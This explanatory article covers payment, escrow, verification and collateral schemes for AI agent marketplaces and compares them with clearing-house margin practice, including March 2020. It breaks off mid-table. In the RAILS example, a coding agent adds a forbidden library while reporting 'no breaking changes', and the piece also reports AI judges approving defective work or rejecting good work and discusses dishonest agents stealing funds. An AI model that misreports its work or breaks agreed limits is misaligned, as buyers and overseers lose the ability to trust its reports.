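Both groups reported the flaws to the companies concerned and proposed repairs. For example, a server can record each payment and the item it bought before releasing anything, then refuse to accept that payment again. This would stop the repeated deliveries, but the buyer would still pay in step 5 for a report that arrives in step 6.

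### How A402 ties the payment to the result

A402 is a design for closing that gap. It relies on trusted hardware, a processor with a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The buyer deposits money on the blockchain once and can then send many requests to the same seller. For the $2 report, the exchange has four steps:

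1. The buyer's vault, a program that manages the deposit from inside trusted hardware, sets aside $2 and sends the request to the seller. If no valid reply arrives in time, the buyer can spend the $2 elsewhere.
2. The seller's trusted hardware produces the report and picks a random secret number. It encrypts the report with that number. It also prepares a signature that claims the $2 but is invalid until someone adds the same number. It sends the encrypted report and the incomplete signature to the vault.
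3. The vault checks the incomplete signature and approves the payment, on condition that the seller reveals the number.
4. The seller normally sends the number straight to the vault, which decrypts the report and credits the $2. If the vault does not respond, the seller can complete the signature and claim its money on the blockchain.

The incomplete signature is called an adaptor signature, and completing it gives the secret away. In the type that Li, Wang and colleagues use, a completed signature contains a number s, the incomplete one contains a number ŝ, and the secret t is the difference:

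s = ŝ + t, so t = s − ŝ.

If ŝ were 41 and the seller published a completed signature with s = 58, the vault could subtract to get t = 17 and decrypt the report. (Real signatures use numbers of about 77 digits, and the sums wrap around at a fixed limit.) The seller therefore cannot collect the money without releasing the report.

The trusted hardware creates the incomplete signature only after running the agreed program on the buyer's request. This stops a seller from encrypting nonsense, which the signature alone would not prevent.

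In tests, a prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second and completed each in 0.34 to 0.37 seconds. That time includes a fixed 0.2-second delay in place of the service, so these figures measure the payment system and not a working AI service. Opening and closing a channel on Ethereum cost $3.35 at the fees and prices the researchers assumed, however many requests went through it. They calculated that 100 separate x402 payments would cost $95.02. On those figures, A402 is cheaper from the fourth request onwards.

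That comparison overstates A402's advantage over x402. Most x402 payments are on Base and Solana, where fees are much lower than on Ethereum, and x402's batch settlement also avoids a transfer for every purchase. A402's main advantage is that the buyer doesn't have to pay before getting the work, and the seller doesn't have to hand over the work before being paid.

It does this by making the hardware the trusted third party. Both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer, its attestations and the blockchain. They must also assume that nobody can extract secrets by observing the chip from outside, for example through its timing, because the design does not address such attacks. If the vault failed permanently after approving a payment, the seller could still collect, and the buyer might be left with the secret number but no encrypted report to use it on. Running several copies of the vault,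 as the researchers suggest, would make this less likely.

The hardware can show that a certain program ran, but not that its output is good. If the law firm from the earlier example buys its translation through A402, it can be sure that the agreed model processed its 300 pages, but the model may still have mistranslated a clause. A402 is best for services such as database queries or calculations, where running the right program is most of what the buyer wants.

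### When delivery takes days

Many purchases are too slow for a four-step exchange. A flight booking, a parcel or a freelance design may take days to deliver, and the buyer may cancel in the meantime. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes a refundable hold, much like the one a hotel places on a credit card. The buyer's money goes into escrow on a blockchain for a limited time. The seller receives it after delivering, and the buyer can take it back once the time runs out.

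The seller's booking system and the escrow have separate time limits. If the escrow expires first, an airline may issue a ticket to a buyer who can reclaim the fare. If the airline's reservation expires first, the buyer's money stays locked up for a seat that someone else can buy. The protocol therefore sets a deadline for issuing the ticket that leaves time for the payment to go through. Suppose that sending a transaction, getting it onto the blockchain and making it final could take ten minutes, including any difference between the two systems' clocks. If the hold ends at 18:00, the airline must issue the ticket by 17:50.

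The company that runs the protocol, called the operator, decides when to release the money and relies on the seller's system to report that the ticket exists. The operator signs a receipt, but Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that this proves only that the operator made the claim. A buyer who never received the ticket can challenge the payment or ask for a refund. Relying on the seller's report is reasonable for airlines and hotels, whose records a customer can check, but less so for an unknown seller. The protocol is a design with no measured results so far.

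In the Agent Commerce Protocol, from the crypto project Virtuals, the buyer's money goes into escrow, and an evaluator agent examines the work and decides whether to release the payment. This allows for work that no booking system could confirm, such as a market analysis. However, *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) points out that the evaluator earns a fee and participates in the same market. An evaluator that rejects a lot of work may get more business if buyers choose the evaluators, and one that earns the same $10 whatever it decides has little reason to spend an hour examining the work.

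### The evidence rule in RAILS

RAILS is a specification for making that decision more carefully. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, of Evolutionairy AI, describe it as a clearing house for agents, but they use "clearing" to mean deciding whether an agent has met its obligation. RAILS never becomes a party to the trade and holds no money. It sends instructions to an escrow service or a payment network, which moves the funds.

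Before work starts, both sides sign a document that states the task, what the agent must not do, how they will judge the result, and which evidence they will accept. They also choose a panel of verifiers, which may be simple programs, AI models or people. Each verifier returns a verdict and a list of the evidence it used.

RAILS grades this evidence. The agent's own report has the lowest grade, and the same report cryptographically signed by the agent is one step higher. A signed statement from a third-party witness and a signed receipt from an outside system with no interest in the result are both above that, and RAILS does not rank these two against each other. Records attested by trusted hardware are higher still, and a mathematical proof that the work is correct has the highest grade.

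The parties agree on a minimum grade of evidence, which the specification calls the floor. A verdict takes the grade of its weakest evidence, and a verdict below the floor does not count as a vote. Each remaining vote counts in proportion to the verifier's past reliability. The central rule is that no financially material payment may rest on evidence below the floor.

The proof of this property is short because the rule for counting votes already excludes weak evidence. It assumes that the system grades the evidence correctly, that verifiers are honest about what they used, and that the floor is the one the parties meant to set.

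The grading does not rank witness statements and outside receipts against each other, so a verifier that uses both gets the grade below them, that of the agent's own signature. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan intend this, so that nobody can combine several weak pieces of evidence into a strong one. But if the floor is a witness statement, a verifier that also reads a receipt loses its vote, which gives it a reason not to read a receipt that might expose a mistake.

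### A $1,500 bug fix

The main example is a company that hires a coding agent for $1,500 to fix a bug in its payment system. The bug charges customers twice when the system receives the same notification again within five seconds. The agent has 24 hours and posts $500 in collateral. It must not add outside software libraries without permission, and the company will pay only on evidence attested by trusted hardware.

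The agent fixes the bug and every test passes, but it also adds a forbidden library and reports, "Issue resolved, no breaking changes." Six verifiers examine the work. A program that compares the list of libraries with the contract finds the forbidden one and fails the job. The other five pass it, including a human engineer who missed the library and an AI judge that relied on the agent's report. The AI judge discloses that report as part of its evidence, so its verdict falls below the floor and does not count.

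RAILS finds that the agent did the work but broke the rules. It releases $1,300 and withholds $200, the estimated cost of removing the library. The $500 in collateral stays locked for another 24 hours in case either side appeals.

This result came mostly from the automatic library check, although De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan present it as the evidence rule at work. Counting the AI judge's vote would not have hidden the library. To produce this result, the panel's rules would also have to include an exception that makes a single breach enough. RAILS normally decides by weighted majority, and with equal weights the library check would have been outvoted four to one.

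In a second example, the payment is valid but the buyer gets the wrong product. A user asks an agent for a 100-watt laptop charger costing up to $60. The agent orders a 65-watt model for $45 from an approved shop, which delivers what was ordered, so the payment network has no grounds for a refund. RAILS would compare an outside product record with the user's signed instructions and find the agent at fault. That works only if the signed instructions say 100 watts. If the agent misread the user and wrote 65 watts in them, every check would pass.

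### Matching the checks to the risk

Six verifiers would be too many for a $5 job, so RAILS calculates an exposure score before work starts and uses it to place each job in one of four bands. The score depends on the agent's powers, the money at stake, how clear the task is, whether anyone can undo the work, the agent's record and how sensitive the field is.

| Band | Who checks the work | When payment becomes final | Collateral |
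|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One automatic check | Immediately | None |
| Moderate | Automatic checks and an AI judge | After a short appeal period | Small |
| Elevated | Several kinds of verifier | After a period in escrow | Moderate |
| Critical | Several kinds of verifier and a human | After a longer delay | Full |

The bug fix is in the moderate band, with collateral equal to a third of the fee. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan compare this collateral to the margin a clearing house collects. But a clearing house can estimate a swap's likely losses from past price movements, whereas the score that determines the band adds up ratings of things like ambiguity and sensitivity, which have no common unit. Whoever runs the system must choose the weights and the thresholds between bands. The proof about evidence does not show whether $500 would cover the damage from a failed job.

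### What the tests covered

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested a working version of RAILS on invented cases. One set of tests included about 1.23 million events in which someone forged evidence, lied about it or tried to lower the floor, and no payment broke the evidence rule. They describe this as a check that the software follows its specification, and it does not show how often such attacks would succeed in a real market. Catching a dishonest verifier took a median of about 547 rounds when 2% of cases were audited, and still took 46 when 40% were audited.

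In June 2026, they also gave nine AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral 180 invented completion reports. Some reports described good work and others hid a defect. When the models had only the agent's own report, they approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. Mistral Large approved 86.7%. Three Claude models and GPT-5.5 approved none, but they also rejected at least half of the good work, so they were not detecting the defects.

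Suppose 100 agents each submit a $1,500 job with only their own report as evidence, and ten of the jobs are defective. A judge like Mistral Large would approve payment for about nine of the ten, costing buyers about $13,500. A judge like GPT-5.5 would approve none of them, but it would also refuse payment to at least 45 of the 90 honest workers, who would be owed at least $67,500 in total. Neither judge could do much better, because some of the good and bad reports had identical wording.

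RAILS with a high floor also pays for none of the defective work, but it has a similar drawback. In another simulation, when it required attested evidence for every job, the available evidence was so thin that it paid for nothing. Relaxing the floor for small jobs raised the share it could pay for to 40.7%.

The AI judges did far better when they had an attested log that named the failing tests, and all nine then caught every defect. This suggests that a hub should put more effort into making agents produce test records than into choosing which model reads them.

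The tests of RAILS used no production traffic, so its performance on real jobs has not yet been shown. Its rules for collateral and forfeiture have been written but not implemented. The company plans to sell reliability scores for AI output that would feed into RAILS, so it has an interest in showing that AI judges are unreliable on their own.

### Work that needs judgement

Someone has to judge whether a market analysis is insightful or a design is attractive, because a test log can't show this, and AI models are still poor at some judgements of this kind. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already rated. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' ratings 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher.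 Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the test cannot rank the models reliably. Judging a research proposal is also harder than judging a finished job, because nobody yet knows whether the research will work. An AI judge should do better on a translation, where it can compare each sentence with the original. But TASTE shows that a model can do work very well and still judge it poorly, since some of the models that scored near chance were among the best at general agent tasks.

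The researchers' own disagreements matter more for payment disputes. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals, and 68% when they had discussed them and felt strongly confident. It reached 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with a clear gap between the scores. A payment dispute seldom has a clear gap, because the buyer and the worker have already looked at the same work and disagreed. Adding human arbitrators may therefore help less than buyers expect. Circle plans to use both human and AI arbitrators on its Arc blockchain to decide whether to release payment for disputed work, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*. Its chief executive did not describe the system as already running.

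RAILS closes an obligation as unverifiable if the evidence is too weak, or if the verifiers disagree and no appeal resolves the dispute. This happened in the tests when the only sign of a defect was an informal, unsigned note. RAILS had to ignore such notes because a floor high enough to keep out forged notes also keeps out true ones. Claude Opus 4.8 read the notes and caught all but one of the defects.

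An unverifiable result produces no payment instruction, so the parties must agree in advance who gets the money in escrow. If it goes back to the buyer, a dishonest buyer can get free work by withholding the access or approvals that would prove the job was done. If it goes to the worker, a dishonest worker has a reason to keep poor records. Splitting it halves the reward for cheating, but an honest worker who cannot prove it completed a $1,500 job loses $750.

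RAILS is also of little use when the buyer can easily check the work by running tests it already has. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that such a buyer does not need a panel. That leaves jobs where strong evidence exists but the buyer cannot easily check it alone. Examples might include a bug fix in a system the buyer does not understand, or a large delivery of data from a supplier in another country. For a design or an analysis, the buyer may do better to pay in small stages and stop when it is unhappy, so that neither side has much at stake at any time.

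## Collateral for agents: the Agentic Risk Standard, bonds and stakes

Escrow protects the fee for a job, but not the money or property that an agent handles while doing it. An agent hired for $20 to exchange $10,000 into Canadian dollars needs the $10,000 before anyone can judge its work. If it loses that money, escrow can refund only the $20 fee. A hub could ask the deployer for collateral, as a clearing house asks its members for initial margin, but it would have to decide how much to require.

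### How a clearing house sizes initial margin

Initial margin must cover, up to a chosen confidence level, the loss that price moves could cause while a clearing house closes out a failed member's positions. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) set that level at 99% or more and, as a general guide, the close-out period at two business days or more, or five in less liquid markets. The UK's rules, in *Chapter VI Margins*, require 99.5% and five days for derivatives traded outside exchanges. The price data must cover at least the latest 12 months and include periods of stress.

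Take the bank's £10 million swap with two years left, where a rise of 0.2 percentage points in interest rates cost £40,000. Suppose daily changes in the two-year rate have had a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. If the changes are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation over five days is 0.05 × √5, or 0.112 points. In 99.5% of cases, the rate will rise by less than 2.576 times that, or 0.288 points. The margin is therefore 0.288% × £10 million × 2 years, or about £57,600. With a two-day close-out and 99% confidence, it would be about £32,900.

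Large price moves happen more often than a normal distribution predicts, so many clearing houses calculate margin from past price moves instead. According to CCP12's *Primer on Initial Margin* (2018), clearing houses commonly scale past moves to current volatility, revalue the member's portfolio under each one, and take the loss at the chosen confidence level. They compare margin with actual gains and losses every day and recalibrate the model if losses exceed margin too often.

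New products have no price history. The UK rules call for conservative assumptions until data are available, and CCP12 mentions using data from similar products. Agents would need similar methods from the start.

### What could replace a price history

Losses on a swap can be small or large, but an agent that exchanges currency will usually lose nothing and occasionally lose everything. Setting collateral by a confidence level works badly for a single job of this kind. At 99% confidence, an agent with a 2% chance of losing the money must post collateral for the full amount, while an agent with a 0.5% chance posts none.

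The method works better for a deployer with many jobs. Suppose its agents hold $100 for each of 100 customers, and each job independently has a 15% chance of losing the money. On average 15 jobs fail, and in 99% of cases no more than 24 do, so $2,400 of collateral is enough, whereas covering each job separately would require $10,000. But agents that share a model may all fail together, and then $2,400 would be far too little.

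The hub also has to know the agent's failure rate. An agent that has completed 100 jobs without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3%, because an agent with that rate would have such a run about one time in 20. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 jobs without a failure. If the deployer then changes the model, the prompt or the tools, the old record may no longer apply. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) names such changes as a reason reputation is a poor guide to agents.

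Insurers are trying other evidence. Klaimee, a startup that insures agents, says it scans public data, asks 30 questions about governance and runs more than 100 tests, such as attempts to make the agent leak data. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC, another startup, has developed a safety standard with safeguards that auditors can check. Such tests can reveal weaknesses, but they don't show how often an agent fails in ordinary work, because the tester picks the cases. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) draws on the history of cyber insurance and proposes estimating losses from scenarios and from maps of what each agent depends on.

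The closest equivalent to a price history may be a log of an agent's actions. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing an agent's risk from such logs. The logs would be most useful for agents that already have many customers.

### A $10 currency exchange

Fortune (2026) reported that researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and the companies Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs published the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) in April 2026. ARS sets rules for holding and releasing money during an agent's job. The agent's fee stays in escrow until an evaluator has checked the work. If the job also requires the user's own money, called the principal, the user can pay an underwriter to insure that money. The underwriter may ask the agent's deployer for collateral.

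The designers of ARS illustrate it with a user called Andy, who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. Andy's assistant agent asks a currency agent to do the exchange by a deadline, for a fee of $0.50 on success.
2. The currency agent asks for $2.00. Both sides sign the new terms, and every later step must refer to that signed agreement.
3. The assistant puts the $2.00 fee in escrow.
4. The currency agent requests the $10. The underwriter agrees to insure it for a premium of $0.20, provided that the agent's deployer posts $1 in collateral. Andy pays the premium and the deployer posts the collateral.
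5. The assistant approves the release of the $10, and either Andy or the underwriter must approve it too.
6. The currency agent makes the exchange through a bank and submits the receipt. The evaluator compares it with the agreement.

If the exchange succeeds, the currency agent gets its fee and the deployer gets its collateral back. If the money is gone, Andy gets his fee back and files a claim. The table assumes that the policy covers the whole loss and that the deployer did not take the money.

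| Party | If the exchange succeeds | If the agent loses the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Andy | Pays $2.20 and has his Canadian dollars | Recovers the $10 and the fee, but not the $0.20 premium |
| The deployer | Earns $2.00 | Loses its $1 collateral |
| The underwriter | Keeps $0.20 | Pays $9 and keeps $0.20 |

Andy can decline the premium, and the deployer can refuse to post collateral. The job then stops unless Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk himself.

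If the deployer steals the $10 and forfeits $1, it is still $9 ahead. Collateral this small can make a deployer more careful, but it won't deter one that expects to get away with theft.

### How ARS sets the collateral and the premium

ARS's designers suggest simple formulas for both amounts. Let M be the user's money at risk and p the underwriter's estimate of the chance that the agent loses it. The collateral D is a fraction σ(p) of M:

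σ(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(p − m)))

D = σ(p) × M

The midpoint m is the chance of failure at which the deployer must post half of M. The steepness s sets how quickly the fraction rises around that point. The premium covers the underwriter's expected loss on the rest, plus a loading λ for costs, profit and bad luck:

premium = p × (1 − σ(p)) × M × (1 + λ)

Suppose M is $100, m is 0.20, s is 10 and λ is 0.2. For a job with a 15% chance of failure, σ(p) is 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 0.378. The deployer posts $37.75, and the user pays 0.15 × 0.622 × $100 × 1.2, or $11.20. The table compares this job with a safer and a riskier one.

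| Chance of failure | Collateral | Premium | User's expected loss without insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $14.19 | $2.06 | $2.00 |
| 15% | $37.75 | $11.20 | $15.00 |
| 50% | $95.26 | $2.85 | $50.00 |

The riskiest job has a lower premium than the middle one because its collateral covers almost the whole loss, while the middle job's collateral covers only about a third of a possible $100 loss. A clearing house applying a 99% confidence level would require all $100 for the middle job. ARS can require less because the underwriter's own money covers the rest, which makes the collateral more like an insurance deductible than initial margin.

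These formulas also put off users with safe jobs. A user who agrees with the underwriter about p, and cares only about average losses, will buy insurance when p × M exceeds the premium. This simplifies to

σ(p) > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ at 0.2, σ(p) must exceed one sixth. The 2% job is just below that threshold, so its $2.06 premium exceeds the user's expected loss of $2.00. With λ at 1, σ(p) must exceed one half, so only jobs riskier than the midpoint qualify. Risk-averse users would pay more than their expected loss, but the safest jobs would still be the first to drop out.

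### What the simulation found

ARS's designers tested the formulas on 5,000 simulated jobs. The median job put about $55 at risk, and the average chance of failure was 15%. Users estimated the risk from 100 past transactions. The rate at which deployers agreed to post collateral fell from 90% when the collateral was close to zero to 10% when it equalled the full amount. If a deployer refused, the user went ahead without insurance half the time. The designers invented these rates, so the results can show how the parts of the system affect one another but not how much real users would save.

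When the underwriter knew the true risks and added no loading, users insured 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than with no insurance available. With a loading of 1, they insured 12.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 24% lower.

The underwriter lost $1,412 with no loading, but made $3,419 with a loading of 0.1 and $9,431 with a loading of 0.6. The designers conclude that a positive loading is necessary. But a premium without loading should break even on average, so the $1,412 loss may be bad luck in a single run. An underwriter still needs a loading or its own capital to survive such losses.

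Misjudging the risk cost far more. With no loading, an underwriter that missed every risk lost $67,483, or about $13.50 per job in the simulation. It set p to zero for every job, so the premium was also zero. Because the insurance was free, users took it on 82% of jobs. A hub therefore should not treat high demand for its guarantees as a sign that it has priced them well.

The simulation also counted failures that collateral prevented by stopping risky jobs, but the figures contradict one another. For one set of runs, the designers give about 19% as the highest reduction in failures, yet they report reductions of 40% to 42% elsewhere in the same set. The figures are therefore not good evidence of how many failures collateral would prevent.

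### Who decides, who receives the money and who loses it

The table compares ARS with four designs that rely on bonds or stakes.

| Design | Who posts the money | Who decides on forfeiture | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | The deployer, with an underwriter covering the rest | An evaluator | The user |
| Hu and Chen | An insurer, with a possible deductible from the agent | The insurer, then a verifier if the user appeals | The user |
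| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The deployer or a surety | Nobody if the claim goes unchallenged, otherwise arbitrators | The customer |
| Hua and colleagues | The deployer | An independent verifier running a fixed check | The user who reports the breach |
| Tomašev and colleagues | The agent | An independent AI overseer | The harmed party or an insurance pool |

The last design, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), would require a bond before an agent takes on high-consequence tasks. The bond would be forfeited only if an overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Fault matters less in the design of Bindschaedler and colleagues. A recovery program first tries to repair the damage, for example by restoring a database from a snapshot. The bond then pays for the remaining loss by a formula, such as a set amount per lost row and per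 minute of downtime. A formula is easier to apply than a judgement about negligence, but it works only for harm that somebody could describe in advance.

The table lists the agent as posting the bond in Tomašev and colleagues' design, but the money belongs to the agent's deployer. An agent may have a wallet, but losing its contents does not make the agent more careful unless someone changes the software. Forfeiture works through the deployer, which can add checks, switch models or stop offering the service. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore tie every agent's identity to a verified legal owner. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) similarly passes rewards and penalties to the person responsible for each agent.

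Hu and Chen's insurer takes over most of the loss, which weakens this incentive. They acknowledge that insured agents may take greater risks and that the riskiest agents will be the most eager to buy insurance. But in return for its stake, the insurer gets access to the agent's private logs, and it can charge an agent that looks unsafe more or refuse to insure it.

They prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by departing from it, under three conditions. The insurer's stake must cover the user's loss, appealing must be worth its cost to the user, and the agent must have more to lose than to gain by cheating:

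deductible + value of future business > gain from cheating.

For Andy's currency agent, the gain is $10 and the collateral is $1, so the deployer must value its future business at more than $9. An established exchange easily meets that condition, but a deployer that plans to disappear tomorrow would have to post the whole $10.

Blockchains that punish misconduct usually destroy the offender's stake, and *STAKESURE* (2024) proposes using it to compensate the victims instead. This is fairer, but it gives people a reason to pose as victims. The email assistant in Hua and colleagues' example has a reserve of 1 ether, enough for ten payouts. A dishonest deployer could pose as a customer, make the assistant break its promise in ten sessions, and collect the whole reserve before any real customer files a claim. Hua and colleagues point out that customers can check the reserve before each session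 and that such a fraud would ruin the deployer's reputation. However, the reserve could still run out between a customer's check and their claim.

### When the harm is larger than the bond

A bond can't pay out more than it contains. Bindschaedler and colleagues set a payout limit for each type of action and a bond of ten times that limit. For database errors, for example, the limit is $1,000 and the bond is $10,000. The customer bears any loss above $1,000. In their tests, the bond covered bursts of eight failures, but a burst of 16 exhausted it.

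A deployer with little money also has little reason to prevent a large loss. The maintenance firm's agents, for example, could wipe 50 customers' databases, at a cost of $10 million. If the chance of this happening this year is 1%, and a $20,000 safeguard would cut it to 0.1%, the safeguard reduces customers' expected losses by 0.9% of $10 million, or $90,000, so it is worth buying. But if the firm owns only $50,000, it can lose no more than that, and the safeguard saves it an expected $450.

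Taking the firm's $50,000 as a bond would guarantee customers at least that much, but would not change the firm's decision. The firm would need about $2.2 million at stake before the safeguard paid for itself, since 0.9% of $2.2 million is roughly $20,000. So a bond could prevent the harm without being large enough to compensate for it, but this firm has far less than $2.2 million.

An insurer with $10 million could post the bond instead. Before any loading, it would charge the firm about $100,000 a year without the safeguard and $10,000 with it, so the firm would save $90,000 in premiums by spending $20,000 on the safeguard. The insurer needs access to the logs to check that the safeguard is in place and working. If no insurer will accept the risk, or the firm cannot afford the $30,000, the hub should limit how many databases the firm's agents can change.

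A deployer that has lost a bond could also return with a new identity and a clean record, since registering an agent is evidently easy. ERC-8004 is a registry that gives agents identities and ratings on several blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most of these identities never become active agents, and that 53% of those on Ethereum lack a link to the file that should describe the agent. Checking an agent's legal owner makes it harder for a deployer to start again, but the owner may be a company with no assets. A hub could ask a small firm's parent company or directors to promise repayment, as sureties do with contractors.

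### When the judge is wrong

Hu and Chen's proof assumes a verifier that never makes a mistake. Even with clearer records, Hua and colleagues' verifier caught only 79.8% of violating runs and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the rest. If it checked 1,000 sessions, 20 of which contained a violation, it would catch about 16 violations and wrongly flag about 73 of the other 980 sessions, so more than four fifths of the penalties would fall on agents that had done nothing wrong.

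Errors also weaken the reason to behave. Let S be the stake, G the gain from cheating, d the share of violations the judge catches and f the share of honest work it wrongly flags. Ignoring future business, an agent that cheats can expect G − d × S, and an honest agent can expect −f × S. Honesty is the better choice only if

S > G / (d − f).

The stake needs to be only just larger than the gain if the judge is perfect, but it must be 1.38 times the gain at Hua and colleagues' rates. At those rates, an honest deployer would also lose an average of 7.4% of its stake each time somebody checked it, so careful firms might stay away.

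In practice the verifier would check only the sessions that users complain about, and users must post a bond to complain, which they lose if the claim fails. If users complained at random, 7.4% of false claims would succeed, so a bond of 8% of the payout would make them unprofitable. But users can choose their cases. In one test, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address. The agent did so, and the verifier flagged the email because her address was not on the approved list. A user who understood this rule could deliberately request such an email and collect the payout, even though the agent had followed instructions.

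Letting claims stand unless somebody objects has a different weakness, which is that checking takes time. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, a challenger posts a bond and wins the claimant's bond if the claim is false. With $100 bonds on both sides and a $20 checking cost, a challenge is worth making only if the challenger thinks the claim is at least 60% likely to be false. Few people will check small or unusual jobs on those terms. When nobody challenged inflated claims in the simulation, uncompensated losses rose to about five times their normal level. When challengers colluded, the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims.

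A hub could reduce these errors by making forfeiture automatic only for breaches that a program can verify from reliable records, such as a payment above an agreed limit. In other cases, the hub should freeze the stake until a person decides. A $10,000 bond justifies the cost of that review but Andy's $1 does not, so for very small jobs the hub would do better to refund the user and accept the cost of occasional mistakes.

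### Who can afford a bond

A bond costs a small deployer more per job than it costs a large one. At a 10% annual cost of capital, locking up $10,000 costs $1,000 a year, which is $1 a job for a deployer with 1,000 jobs a year and $100 a job for one with ten. The large firm also benefits from pooling, as in the example where $2,400 covered 100 jobs. It can point to a long record too, while a new firm that may be just as careful has no way to show it.

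Fees make this worse. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, settling one undisputed claim on Ethereum would cost $167, before any arbitrator's fee. At the lower price they measured on a test network, it would cost about six cents. A hub for small jobs would need to run on a cheap network or keep its accounts off the blockchain. In their tests, a trusted company holding the money reduced losses exactly as much as the blockchain version did.

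Insurance could replace the bond with a smaller regular payment, but not every deployer can buy it. Insurers such as AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI from standard business policies, according to Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, and specialist cover is not yet widely available. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that agents' capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability, which makes them harder to insure. Deployers can take payments on Agentverse, a platform for agents, but *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found no insurance or lending there.

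Matching the bond to the work in progress would help more. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, a bond equal to one maximum payout protected customers as well as a bond ten times larger, as long as failures did not cluster. A newcomer that does one job at a time, with at most $1,000 at risk, therefore needs to lock up only $1,000. The hub could let it run more jobs at once as its record grows, but should be slower to let it take any single job that puts more than its bond at risk, because a dishonest deployer could do 300 small jobs well to steal from the next large one.

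## The margin calls of March 2020: when collateral demands spread stress

After setting a deployer's collateral, a hub must decide when to change it. Asking for more as soon as risk rises protects the hub, but everyone then needs cash at the same time. This happened to the members and clients of clearing houses in March 2020, when the pandemic shut businesses and the main share indices in the US, Europe and the UK fell more than 30% from their recent peaks.

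In February 2020, clearing houses collected about $25 billion of variation margin a day. On 9 March they collected $140 billion, and the figure passed $100 billion on at least five more days that month. These numbers come from *Review of margining practices* (2022), which draws on a survey of about 50 clearing houses and was published jointly by international committees of bank supervisors (the Basel Committee, or BCBS), central banks (CPMI) and securities regulators (IOSCO).

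Clearing houses pass variation margin on to the members whose contracts have gained, but some that call for it during the day keep it until the evening. Intraday calls came to $70 billion on 9 March. Initial margin, which stays at the clearing house, rose by about $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and mid-March. The increase was about 20% for interest rate and currency derivatives, 62% for exchange-traded derivatives and more than 300% for shares. Heavier trading explains little of this, because margin rose by a similar amount when clearing houses recalculated it for the portfolios that members held at the start of March.

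### Who had to find the cash

The banks and brokers that belong to clearing houses coped easily. Their clients, such as investment funds, insurers and pension funds, had more varied experiences. Most of the 48 that answered the survey reported no significant increase in their need for cash, but some needed far more than they had expected. Clients met their largest payments mainly from bank deposits. In March they also relied more on selling assets and on repos, and a quarter had unexpected trouble raising money.

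To meet margin calls, some investors withdrew savings from money market funds, which they treat almost like bank accounts. *Variation margin calls and MMF flows* (2022) combined records of derivatives, fund holdings and daily fund flows, and found that variation margin payments were an important driver of withdrawals from euro funds. Meanwhile, heavily indebted investors sold large amounts of US government bonds, which made prices more volatile in a market others were using to raise cash.

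Regulators lack the data to say how many of these sales paid for margin. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO also caution that margin calls were neither the only nor the main cause of that month's rush for cash. The central banks of the five largest economies responded with measures that included buying more government bonds, and some authorities set up loan programmes. Clients generally avoided fire sales, partly because of this support, so March 2020 does not show how far the damage would have spread without it.

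### How margin calls feed on themselves

The bank can face a margin call on its £10 million swap without losing money on it. The initial margin was £57,600 when the standard deviation of daily rate changes was 0.05 percentage points. If that doubles to 0.10 points, the same formula gives £115,200, even if rates end the week where they began. The bank may sell bonds to pay the difference. If many members do so at once, bond prices fall and become more volatile, and margin rises again. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) call this a margin spiral, according to Bloomberg's *Margin Calls From Clearinghouses Seen Stoking Future Crises*.

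How far a spiral goes depends on how much each round adds to the next. Suppose members must first find an amount C, and every pound they raise by selling leads to k pounds of further margin. If k is less than 1, the total is

C + kC + k²C + … = C / (1 − k).

If C is £100 million, the total is £167 million when k is 0.4 and £500 million when k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the rounds do not shrink, and the spiral continues until members default or someone outside supplies cash. A central bank lowers k by buying bonds, because sales then move prices less.

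Firms that hoard cash raise k. Large US banks nearly doubled their cash between the end of February and early April 2020, from $789 billion to $1.5 trillion, according to BIS figures in Markets Media's *Central banks need to reassess margin increases*. This made each bank safer, but it may have made it harder for firms facing margin calls to borrow.

### What the remedies cost

Clearing houses have several ways to make margin steadier. A floor is a minimum that applies however calm the market is. A buffer is an extra amount that members pay in calm times and can use when margin rises. A long look-back period, often ten years, bases margin on so much price history that a few volatile days hardly change it. A clearing house can also give notice of increases and spread them over time. About 40% of the clearing houses in the survey reported an upper limit on how fast margin should rise, with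 limits ranging from 25% to 80% over five days.

The table applies these remedies to the bank's swap when volatility doubles. It assumes an £80,000 floor, a 25% buffer, ten years of prices that include one equally volatile year, and a limit of 25% a week.

| Rule | Collected beforehand | Called in the first week | Still missing after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | £57,600 | £57,600 | None |
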